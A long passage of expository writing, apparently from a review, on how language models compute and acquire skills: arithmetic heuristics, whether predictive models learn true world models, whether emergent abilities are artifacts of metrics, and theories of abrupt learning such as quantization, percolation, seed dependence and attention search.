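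The researchers then switched neurons off to test whether the rules mattered. On problems where a rule applied, removing all of its neurons reduced accuracy from about 95% to 66% on average. Other rules still favoured the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. Removing neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that didn't apply.

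The model's mistakes also fit this account. Enough rules applied to the problems it got wrong, but their combined boost to the right answer was slightly weaker. The researchers tracked the collection of rules through Pythia-6.9B's training and found that it grew gradually. They saw no sign that the model had relied on a different method earlier.

This account can be reconciled with the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be reading the circle with T = 2. The models may therefore store numbers in an orderly way and calculate with many partial rules. The pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku look similar, with one set of features for approximate size and another for the last digit.

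Researchers still disagree about whether such a collection of rules should be called an algorithm. It is less general than the school method, which repeats the same step for each column and so works on numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues, like Kantamneni and Tegmark, tested only numbers that fit into a single token, and nothing they found would automatically extend to longer ones. GPT-3's accuracy fell steeply as numbers got longer, as one would expect from rules of this kind. Models that split numbers into separate digits may have learned something different.

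### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The board games may also give too favourable an impression. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model builds on the right structure when it has to learn a new task. They trained a toy transformer on simulated planets moving around a sun, and it predicted their paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not trained on. The simulation used Newton's law, under which the gravitational force between two bodies is

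F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model a little further to predict the force on the planet. If it had already represented the planets in Newton's terms, a few examples should have been enough. But its predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula to describe them, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the dataset.

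This result shows that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a model has found the underlying law. It is still consistent with the argument that prediction rewards useful skills. The original training rewarded the model for predicting positions, and Kepler predicted planetary positions very accurately from geometric patterns decades before Newton explained them.

Researchers ran a similar test on Othello models. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model on a few labelled games, and examined how it labelled others. A model that relied on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves, and should usually distinguish between different positions. The models showed only a weak tendency to do this. They relied more on the set of legal next moves, which can be the same for two different boards.

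Li and colleagues' interventions still show that Othello-GPT uses its internal record of the board to predict moves. The new test measures whether a model also uses the board when it learns a different task. Even a model with an accurate record may rely on the set of legal moves instead, because that set is closer to what its original training rewarded. Vafa and colleagues found that models that relied more on the true state did better when trained on new tasks that depended on it.

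## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the measurement make it look so?

GPT-3's score on two-digit addition jumped with scale, and by 2022 researchers had found similar jumps in several families of models. They took these jumps as evidence that abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. A year later, three Stanford researchers argued that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. People in this debate often confuse three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that a test score jumps, that the underlying skill jumps, and that nobody could have predicted the jump.

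### Thresholds in model size

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, counted an ability as emergent if models do no better than guessing up to a certain size and much better above it. They collected examples from earlier papers, including these:

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
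| School word problems with chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (four-option exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (whether a word means the same in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

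A threshold here is the model size at which the score first rises above guessing, and a model of that size may still do poorly at the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti and colleagues, reports that the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got only 8% of three-digit additions right, compared with 1% for the next smaller model.

The thresholds are also rough, because developers train only a few model sizes. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context with one example in the prompt, and Brown and colleagues suspected that its design or its next-token objective was the cause. PaLM later beat chance with the same kind of design, so more scale was enough. But PaLM had no version between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, so the ability could have appeared anywhere in that range.

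The threshold for an ability also differs between model families. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion were close to chance. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters outperformed the largest GPT-3 on MMLU, though it was trained with less compute but on more and better-filtered text.

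### BIG-bench's "breakthroughness"

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, for which 450 researchers put together 204 tasks. As Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* explains, larger models did steadily better on most of these tasks, but on some the score stayed near zero and then jumped. The BIG-bench researchers called this "breakthrough" behaviour and measured it as follows:

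breakthroughness = ±(highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared changes between neighbouring model sizes)

The sign is positive if the highest score comes from a larger model than the lowest. Suppose four models, from smallest to largest, score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The changes are 5, 10 and 70 points, and their squares are 25, 100 and 4,900. The median square is 100 and the scores span 85 points, so the breakthroughness is 85 / √100 = 8.5. If the scores had risen evenly from 5% to 90%, the breakthroughness would have been 3.

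The measure gets very large when most neighbouring models score almost the same and one increase in size accounts for nearly all the improvement. It also depends on the number of models, since an even rise over 13 sizes already gives 12. A high value therefore shows only that the score rose unevenly. The BIG-bench researchers noticed that some jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit.

### How steady progress can produce a jump

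Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this observation into a general argument. They start from the scaling laws, under which the loss falls smoothly as models grow. If a model's loss on each token of a correct answer is ℓ, the probability it gives to that token is

p = e^(−ℓ)

This also rises smoothly with size. Now suppose that an answer has K tokens and the test counts it as right only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, then

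exact-match score ≈ p^K

Another way to score the same answers is to count how many tokens are wrong, which is on average K(1 − p). Schaeffer and colleagues used a version of this called token edit distance, which also counts missing and extra tokens. For an answer of five tokens, the two methods give:

| Probability of each correct token | Exact-match score | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
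| 0.2 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of wrong tokens falls evenly, but the exact-match score rises from 0.03 to 0.59, with most of the gain coming toward the end. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that errors in real answers aren't independent, but they found that the formula still reproduced the shape of the published curves.

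The formula alone gives a steepening curve, but small tests and the scarcity of large models make it look like a jump. A model with p = 0.2 would solve about 3 problems in 10,000, so it would probably score zero on a test of 500 problems and appear to lack the skill completely. If one model has p = 0.5 and the next larger one has p = 0.9, the graph has no points between 3% and 59%.

Multiple-choice tests distort progress in a different way, because the score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.28 while a wrong option stays at 0.30, the model still gets no credit. A further rise to 0.31 gives it full credit.

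### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first gave arithmetic problems to the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased when the answers had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more problems to measure low accuracies precisely, and found that even the smallest model beat chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^K predicts.

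Berti and colleagues dispute how smooth these results are. The curves for some answer lengths are irregular, and the graph with the extra problems plots accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% doesn't look dramatic. They also object to edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

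The extra problems show that the small models had some of the skill and seemed to score zero only because the original test had too few problems. They don't show that accuracy rose gradually. The two largest models also differ in size by a factor of 26, and no choice of metric can show what happens at the sizes in between.

The second test was a meta-analysis of BIG-bench. If models change abruptly, the jumps should appear under most reasonable metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% were measured with one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. That share would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those two metrics anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families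 give nearly 90,000 combinations, some of which will look like jumps by chance.

They then rescored multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped, using the Brier score, which is based on the squared errors of the model's probabilities. The jumps disappeared. According to Berti and colleagues, this test covered only three tasks, one of which hadn't jumped under the original metric either. They also think the meta-analysis set the bar too high by requiring a breakthroughness above 100, and would consider values between 20 and 100 as well.

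In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score jumped. They got the same effect with transformers that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only if every character in a sequence was right. These results show that a metric can create a jump in a smoothly improving system, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that language models may still have emergent abilities.

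### Does the underlying skill jump?

Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric explanation in their 2022 paper. They measured the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. In all six, the loss fell as model size increased, even among the small models whose scores stayed close to chance. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues, since the small models were getting better in a way the scores didn't show.

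Wei and colleagues still thought the explanation was incomplete. On the three tasks where the model had to write an answer, the loss curve had an "elbow" at the model size where the score jumped. They also found jumps on other written tasks under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened that evidence by showing that BLEU can itself change sharply. It multiplies the overlaps for runs of one to four words, so an answer with no matching four-word run can score zero. The strongest evidence comes from a task of transcribing text from the phonetic alphabet. Wei notes in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that the loss itself has a large kink on this task, even though loss has no cutoff.

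Wei and colleagues also pointed out that many of the jumps were on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option. These tasks don't require a long answer, so p^K can't explain the jumps. The all-or-nothing scoring of each question doesn't fully explain them either. A test has hundreds or thousands of questions, and if the right option overtook the wrong ones at a different model size for each question, the average score would rise gradually. For the score to jump, the right option has to overtake the wrong ones on many questions at about the same model size.

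Wei and colleagues found that on three multiple-choice tasks, the loss at first fell for both the right and the wrong options as models grew. The larger models gave less extreme probabilities, with fewer options near zero. The gap between right and wrong options widened only at a certain size, and then the scores rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports something similar for six breakthrough tasks. Accuracy rose strongly once a model's perplexity (e raised to the power of its loss) on ordinary text fell below about 8, and in the two largest models the gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point.

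This complicates the use of smooth metrics. A model can improve its loss or its Brier score just by becoming less overconfident, without learning anything about which answer is right. On a question with four options, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors of the four probabilities, and lower is better. Suppose a model knows nothing and gives 0.7 to an option picked at random and 0.1 to each of the others. Its average score is 1.02. If it learns to give every option 0.25, its score improves to

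(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

The model still does no better than guessing. The improvement from 1.02 to 0.75 would look smooth on a graph, but the skill the test is supposed to measure would not have improved.

Du and colleagues found this pattern in their own models. They trained transformers with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 tasks throughout training. They plotted the scores against pre-training loss rather than model size. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained for longer did as well as a larger one with the same loss.

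On eight of the tasks, accuracy improved steadily from the beginning. On two exams (MMLU and a similar Chinese one) and on school word problems in English and Chinese, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with the probability of the right option and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained under both. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but it was still no better than the 0.75 that a uniform guess gets. Havlík thinks this shifts the debate from whether a metric is continuous to how its values compare with guessing.

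Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. In their formula, performance above chance is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the pre-training loss, η is the threshold, and f grows as the loss falls. This describes a bend in the curve, and not necessarily a leap. Accuracy on MMLU rose gradually once it had started to rise. A graph with only a few model sizes could still show this as a jump, because one model might be just above the threshold and the next far below it.

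The test's format might also contribute to the threshold. A model has to learn to answer with the letter of an option before the test can measure its knowledge, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes jumps on MMLU to this learning. But Du and colleagues found no threshold in their models on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format. They think the difference is that MMLU is harder. Their continuous metrics covered only the two exams, so the threshold for word problems still depends on exact-match scoring.

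The number 2.2 applies only to these models, because the loss depends on the training text and how the tokenizer splits it. Models with the same loss can also differ in skill. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and others in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after a change in the type of text.

More recent studies also disagree. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and others trained models on a mixture of web text and invented biographies. The models began to learn the biographical facts abruptly once they were large enough or the share of biographies was high enough, and the jump also appeared in the loss. Sun and Wang, however, analysed 5,755 model entries from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. This is weak evidence against jumps in individual model families, because the models had different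 designs and training data, and averaging over jumps at different sizes gives a smooth curve.

Whether abilities appear suddenly depends on the task. In GPT-3's arithmetic, the small models already had some of the skill, but exact-match scoring hid it. On MMLU, Du and colleagues' models showed no knowledge of the answers until the loss fell to a certain level, whichever metric was used. Neither result establishes that something new formed inside the network at that point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's mechanisms as an open question. Zhao and colleagues also report that separate training runs of the same model can score very differently even on continuous metrics, so a single series of models may make an ability look more or less sudden than it is.

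### Could anyone have predicted the jump?

A sharp jump can still be predictable. If researchers know that the score is p^5 and can forecast p from smaller models, they can also forecast a steep rise in the score. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the transitions were much more predictable than people thought.

But Schaeffer and colleagues explained jumps that had already happened. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected in the same article that their work doesn't explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so "these abilities are still unpredictable". Wei agreed that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the score people care about, but said he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. His team had measured the loss on BIG-bench tasks, which fell smoothly, but they couldn't use it to predict when the scores would rise.

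Long answers magnify small errors in the forecast. Suppose researchers predict that a model will get each token right with a probability of 0.90, and the true figure is 0.95. On five-token answers, they would forecast a score of 59% and get 77%. On 50-token answers, they would forecast 0.5% and get 7.7%, 15 times the forecast.

Thresholds like the one on MMLU are even harder to predict. In arithmetic, the number of wrong digits falls long before the exact-match score rises, which gives researchers some warning. Du and colleagues' models stayed at chance on MMLU even when scored by the probability of the right option, so nothing in the flat part of the curve indicated where it would end. Wei also mentions tasks on which scores get worse over several model sizes and then rise sharply, and he doubts that a different metric would make these predictable. Forecasting methods have improved since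 then, but they still face the same problem.

### Why the change can still be sudden for a user

Even if the choice of metric explained every jump, many users would still experience a sudden change. In Wei's example, a user asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23. An answer of 37 is closer to the correct 38 than −2.591 is, but both are useless to the user. For many tasks, exact match is a good measure of whether a result is usable, even if it may be a poor guide to how a model learns.

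*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply once the athlete's usual jump is close to a metre. We could say both that the athlete's skill improved smoothly and that the athlete couldn't clear the hurdle in March but could in May.

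The effect is much stronger for long tasks. A chain of reasoning often fails if any one step is wrong, so its chance of success is roughly the product of the chances for each step. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 100-step task correctly in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A user would find the first model useless and the last one fairly reliable, though they differ by only about 5 percentage points per step. Models that can notice and correct their own mistakes don't follow this formula exactly, because they can recover from a wrong step.

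The post adds that people often don't know how to break a real task into steps until someone has solved it. Without those steps, they have no per-step probability to measure, so they can't tell whether a model that always fails is close to succeeding or far from it.

A low success rate matters less when the user can easily check the answers. A model that solves a problem 3% of the time looks incapable if it gets one try. But if its attempts are independent, it has about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 100 tries, and a program that tests the solutions can find it. The user can therefore make use of the ability at a model size where an ordinary test, with one try per problem, would barely detect it.

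## Why do some skills arrive abruptly during training?

Some jumps don't come from the way a test is scored. Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning improved sharply within a narrow window of training in the models they studied, even when measured by the loss, which has no cutoff. Researchers have proposed several explanations for jumps like this. A model may learn many small skills one after another, or a task may need several skills at once. Success may depend partly on the random starting point of the training run. Or the model may make no progress on a task until its attention heads learn to attend to the right tokens. More than one of these explanations can be true, since they cover different parts of the problem.

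### Many small skills and a smooth loss curve

If individual skills appear in jumps, it is odd that the total loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is an average over a huge number of small jumps. They made three assumptions:

1. What a model has to learn divides into separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it.
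2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and training finds the most useful ones first.
3. The usefulness of the quanta follows a power law. The k-th quantum helps on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

Suppose that a token costs the model b nats if it lacks the quantum needed to predict it, and a nats if it has it. Once the model has learned the first n quanta, the only avoidable loss comes from tokens that need later ones. Adding up the shares of those tokens gives

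L ≈ a + c(b − a) / n^α

where c depends only on α. The loss is therefore a power law in the number of quanta learned. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, it is also a power law in the size of the model.

With α = 1, for example, the first quantum removes 61% of the avoidable loss and the second removes 15%, but the hundredth removes only 0.006%, even though it helps just as much on the few tokens that need it. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for the Pythia language models. At that exponent, if the theory is right, a model would have to learn roughly 4,000 times as many quanta to halve its avoidable loss.

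Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. The parity of a group of bits (zeros and ones) is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. Each of 500 subtasks was to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100, and some subtasks came up much more often than others. Small networks learned each subtask abruptly after a period of no progress, generally learning the more common ones first, while the total loss followed a smooth power law. So many jumps can add up to a smooth curve, but the researchers had built the separate skills into this data.

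The evidence from real text is mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on about 10 million tokens across seven Pythia models. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, as the theory predicts for a token that needs a single quantum. On most tokens it fell at several sizes. They suggest that these tokens draw on many quanta, just as many genes influence a person's height.

This makes the theory hard to refute, because any gradual curve could be the sum of enough small jumps. Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one training run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. If the loss on those tokens fell gradually when averaged over repeated runs, that would remove the theory's best evidence from language.

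They also searched for quanta directly, by grouping tokens that would change the smallest model's weights in similar ways during training. Many of the groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with a slope of −1.24 on logarithmic axes, while the theory predicted −1.08. They estimated the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory but also with many others.

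### Tasks that need several skills at once

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but many tasks need several of them together. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a small image generator rather than a language model. The generator learned to draw a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small. The training images left out some combinations, including the small blue triangle, which differed from every combination in the training set in at least two of these properties.

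The generator got rough shapes and sizes right early on but kept drawing in red. It learned to use blue for this combination only around the 40th pass through the training data, and small blue triangles then appeared suddenly. A score averaging shape, size and colour rose smoothly over the same period, although the pictures were still wrong.

Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple formula. Suppose a task needs n skills, and at each step of training the model has a probability p of acquiring any skill it still lacks. If the skills are independent and the model never forgets one, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

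(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, this gives:

| Training steps | One skill (%) | All ten skills (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 64 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 87 | 25 |
| 60 | 95 | 62 |
| 80 | 98 | 85 |

Between steps 20 and 60, the chance of having a given skill rises by half, while the chance of having all ten rises fiftyfold because the individual chances multiply. The same multiplication happens under exact-match scoring, but here the task itself requires every skill.

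The formula also implies that a model acquires hard combinations of skills not long after the individual skills. With p = 0.05, the model has an even chance of having a single skill after 14 steps, all of ten skills after 53, and all of a hundred skills after 97.

A model that has learned the component skills may still fail to combine them. In another experiment, Okawa and colleagues trained the generator on combinations in which small shapes were too closely tied to triangles. The generator then drew small triangles when asked for small circles, and further training on some of the missing combinations didn't fix this. The formula assumes that a model with every skill can combine them, but this generator had learned two of its skills as one.

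### Combinations that never occurred in training

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) used mathematics to reach a similar conclusion about the delay. They assume that each piece of text draws on a few random skills, and that a model's avoidable loss shows up as misunderstandings of the text. Their example is the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person knows that "they" means the councilmen. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on the question of who feared violence, all of it avoidable.

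A small change in the total loss can matter a lot, partly because most of that loss is unavoidable. In the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the avoidable part. From this they prove that a model's success on texts that need a particular combination of skills improves almost as fast as its success on texts that need any single skill.

With 10,000 skills, there are over 400 trillion ways to choose four, so most of those combinations can't have occurred in the training text. If a model can handle even a tenth of them, it must be combining skills in ways it never encountered. Arora and Goyal use this argument against the view that everything a model does was already in its training data.

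To prove their result, Arora and Goyal assume that texts mix skills at random. Real texts combine some skills more often than others, and a model could do well on the common combinations and badly on the rare ones. Arora and Goyal also take the scaling law as given and don't model training itself. They prefer the term "slow emergence", since performance on most tasks improves gradually. Their theory is better at explaining why many abilities improve together than why any one jumps.

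### Percolation

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2024) gives a reason why the ability to handle new combinations might itself appear suddenly. The researchers trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" and "telephone", and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. One set of rules fixed the grammar, and another fixed which properties suited which entities, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not. The model had to write sentences, unscramble sentences, and build sentences around given words.

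The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps, it went from almost always choosing the wrong verb for a subject and object to almost always choosing the right one. Soon afterwards, it suddenly got better at unscrambling the sentences that required only grammar and verb choice. The model therefore learned a general rule of the language first, and then several narrower tasks that relied on it improved together.

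The model took longer to learn descriptions. For a long time, its accuracy at matching adjectives to entities was only slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. It then rose to between 30% and 35%. The researchers estimated that memorizing the pairs seen in training could have produced an accuracy of at most 20%, so the model must have been inferring new pairs.

Lubana and colleagues compare this step to percolation, the physics of how scattered connections join into one large network. Draw a line between every entity and property that occur together in the training text. If the text mentions a man walking, a stoic man and a stoic lawyer, the lines lead from "lawyer" through "stoic" and "man" to "walk". A model that can follow them can infer that lawyers walk, even if no sentence mentions it. With few lines, the words form many small clusters and most such inferences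 are impossible. Near a critical number of lines, the clusters begin to merge into one large one. For E entities and K properties, the critical number is about

√(E × K) = √(900 × 18,000) ≈ 4,000

out of 16.2 million conceivable pairs.

The theory predicts that with four times as many properties, the model should need twice as much training before it starts to infer new descriptions, and this was approximately true. But the training needed to learn to unscramble descriptive sentences grew with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. They have no explanation for this. The theory seems to describe how the model learned the classes, but not how it learned to use them in a harder task.

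### Success that depends on the seed

All of these accounts describe a typical training run, but runs of the same model can differ widely. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to do addition, using 200 seeds at each model size. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a model needed a method that works on longer sums than those in training.

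At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one mostly succeeding and the other mostly failing. As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of runs that got more than 20% of the sums right rose gradually, apart from a sharp increase between two and three layers.

This is enough to produce a sudden jump on a graph. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five model sizes, and a developer trains one model of each size. The developer might get two failures followed by three successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Training the five models again with different seeds could put the jump elsewhere. In a similar experiment on counting, with 250 seeds at each size, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy jumped with model size for one seed and rose evenly for another.

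The researchers also scored each sum by the loss on the worst token in its answer, a measure that changes continuously with the model's probabilities. The runs still fell into two groups, so exact-match scoring didn't create the split.

A model does need to reach a minimum size. One-layer models counted almost perfectly within their training lengths but never learned to count beyond them, however wide they were. Above that minimum, larger models usually had a better chance of learning the skill. But when Zhao and colleagues made the counting models wider without adding layers, average accuracy first fell and then rose. It fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving throughout.

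Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU the researchers started from Qwen2.5, a family of open base models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training mixture, most copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. When the share of MMLU questions exceeded 20%, every copy scored around the guessing level or better. Every copy of the model with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level with a 10% share. The split also appeared in the loss on the answers, and a statistical test confirmed it (p < 0.001), whereas the ordinary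 training loss formed a single smooth cluster.

This experiment is limited evidence about the models' knowledge. A score near zero meant that the model wasn't producing valid multiple-choice answers, so the two groups differ mainly in whether they had relearned the format. The copies also shared nearly all their weights at the start, unlike models trained separately from scratch.

A test of English grammar comes closer to showing a real difference in what models learn. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main auxiliary. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second produces the correct "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" On sentences where the rules give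 different answers, three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100% but some scored zero, because each followed one rule consistently, and which rule it followed depended on the random seed.

### Finding the right tokens to attend to

Differences between seeds don't explain what changes inside a model when it finally succeeds. Baherwani and colleagues looked for this change in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had ten training runs for each size, with copies of the weights saved throughout, so they could find when each run acquired a skill. Michaud and colleagues had lacked repeated runs.

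In one task, models had to repeat a sequence, for example by predicting 9 after seeing the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8. With 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs learned this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Continuing a numbered list, one of the skills in Michaud and colleagues' groups, also appeared abruptly.

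In each case, attention changed at the same time. For the repetition task, one head began to attend to the previous token and another to the token it should copy, much as in an induction head. To test whether this change caused the improvement, the researchers took the last copy saved before the skill appeared and the first saved after it. They recorded how certain heads in the later copy divided their attention among the tokens, then made the same heads in the earlier copy divide theirs the same way, without changing any of that copy's weights.

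Replacing the attention patterns of 16 heads was enough to recover most of the improvement. The skill was therefore latent in the earlier copy, in the sense that it could already do nearly everything else the task required but failed because it attended to the wrong tokens.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers chose the 16 heads because each raised the probability of the right answer on the tested prompt, which favours a large effect. They also worked mostly with single prompts, and a model could learn to handle different prompts for the same task at different times. For the repetition task, though, the important heads for one prompt overlapped with those for another nearly five times as much as randomly chosen heads would.

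### The sparse linear-map task

Baherwani and colleagues designed a task with a known right answer to find out why attention patterns are hard to learn. The model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit is the parity of three input bits, whose positions stay the same throughout training. For instance, the first output bit might depend on input bits 2, 7 and 11. If those are 1, 0 and 1, the output bit is 0.

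A partly correct pattern doesn't lower the loss. A model that attends to bits 2 and 7 but misses bit 11 still has only an even chance of being right, and it has to find the right three bits among 560 possible combinations of three out of 16. Training therefore made no visible progress for long periods, and then the loss on one output bit dropped abruptly. During one such drop, two attention heads went from spreading their attention evenly to concentrating on the relevant bits.

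Calculating parity was easy once the model attended to the right bits. When the researchers pushed every attention head towards those bits, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once. The effect was even clearer when each output depended on eight bits, where the ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps and the guided model finished in under 1,000.

The task was hardest when about half of the input bits mattered, probably in part because the number of possible combinations is then largest (12,870 for eight bits out of 16). Longer inputs also made it harder. With 32 bits, models almost always failed unless each output depended on just one bit or on all of them. A second task had a simple pattern, in which each output depended only on three neighbouring cells earlier in the sequence. Longer sequences still delayed learning, and with 512 cells in each state the model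 learned nothing in 10,000 steps.

More attention heads helped in both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues think each head searches for a pattern separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the right one. This could explain why larger Pythia models acquired skills earlier, and why the timing depends on the seed. Making a model larger doesn't always help, however, since extra layers made the linear-map task harder to learn.

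Attention is unlikely to be the obstacle for every skill. The arithmetic rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B accumulated gradually over training, and each rule could help a little by itself. A skill that appears abruptly would be a better test of the theory. If correcting the attention patterns in a copy of the model saved before the skill appeared failed to bring it out, something else must have been missing.

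### How grokking differs

People often confuse these jumps with grokking. In grokking, a network trains on the same small set of examples many times. It soon gets all of them right but fails on new examples, apparently because it has memorised the answers. Then, long after its training loss has levelled off, it suddenly starts to get new examples right. The standard cases are small networks that learn modular addition from part of the addition table.

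Baherwani and colleagues use "abrupt learning" to mean a sudden drop in the training loss itself. The model starts to fit the training examples and to generalise at the same time. In the linear-map task, a model that hasn't found the right three bits does badly on every input, whether or not it saw that input in training.

The distinction matters because developers usually train language models on each piece of text only once or a few times. Lubana and colleagues generated fresh sentences at every step to reflect this, and they argue that explanations of grokking that require perfect memorisation first are unlikely to apply in this setting. Memorisation can still play a part. Their model seemed to rely on remembered pairs of entities and adjectives before it inferred new ones, though it never had a fixed training set that it could get entirely right.

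### From small models to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from very small networks. The Pythia models in the attention study had fewer than 500 million parameters, and the skills were elementary ones that current models acquire early in training. The study leaves open whether its findings hold for larger models and more sophisticated skills. Okawa and colleagues also warn against applying their results directly to large models.

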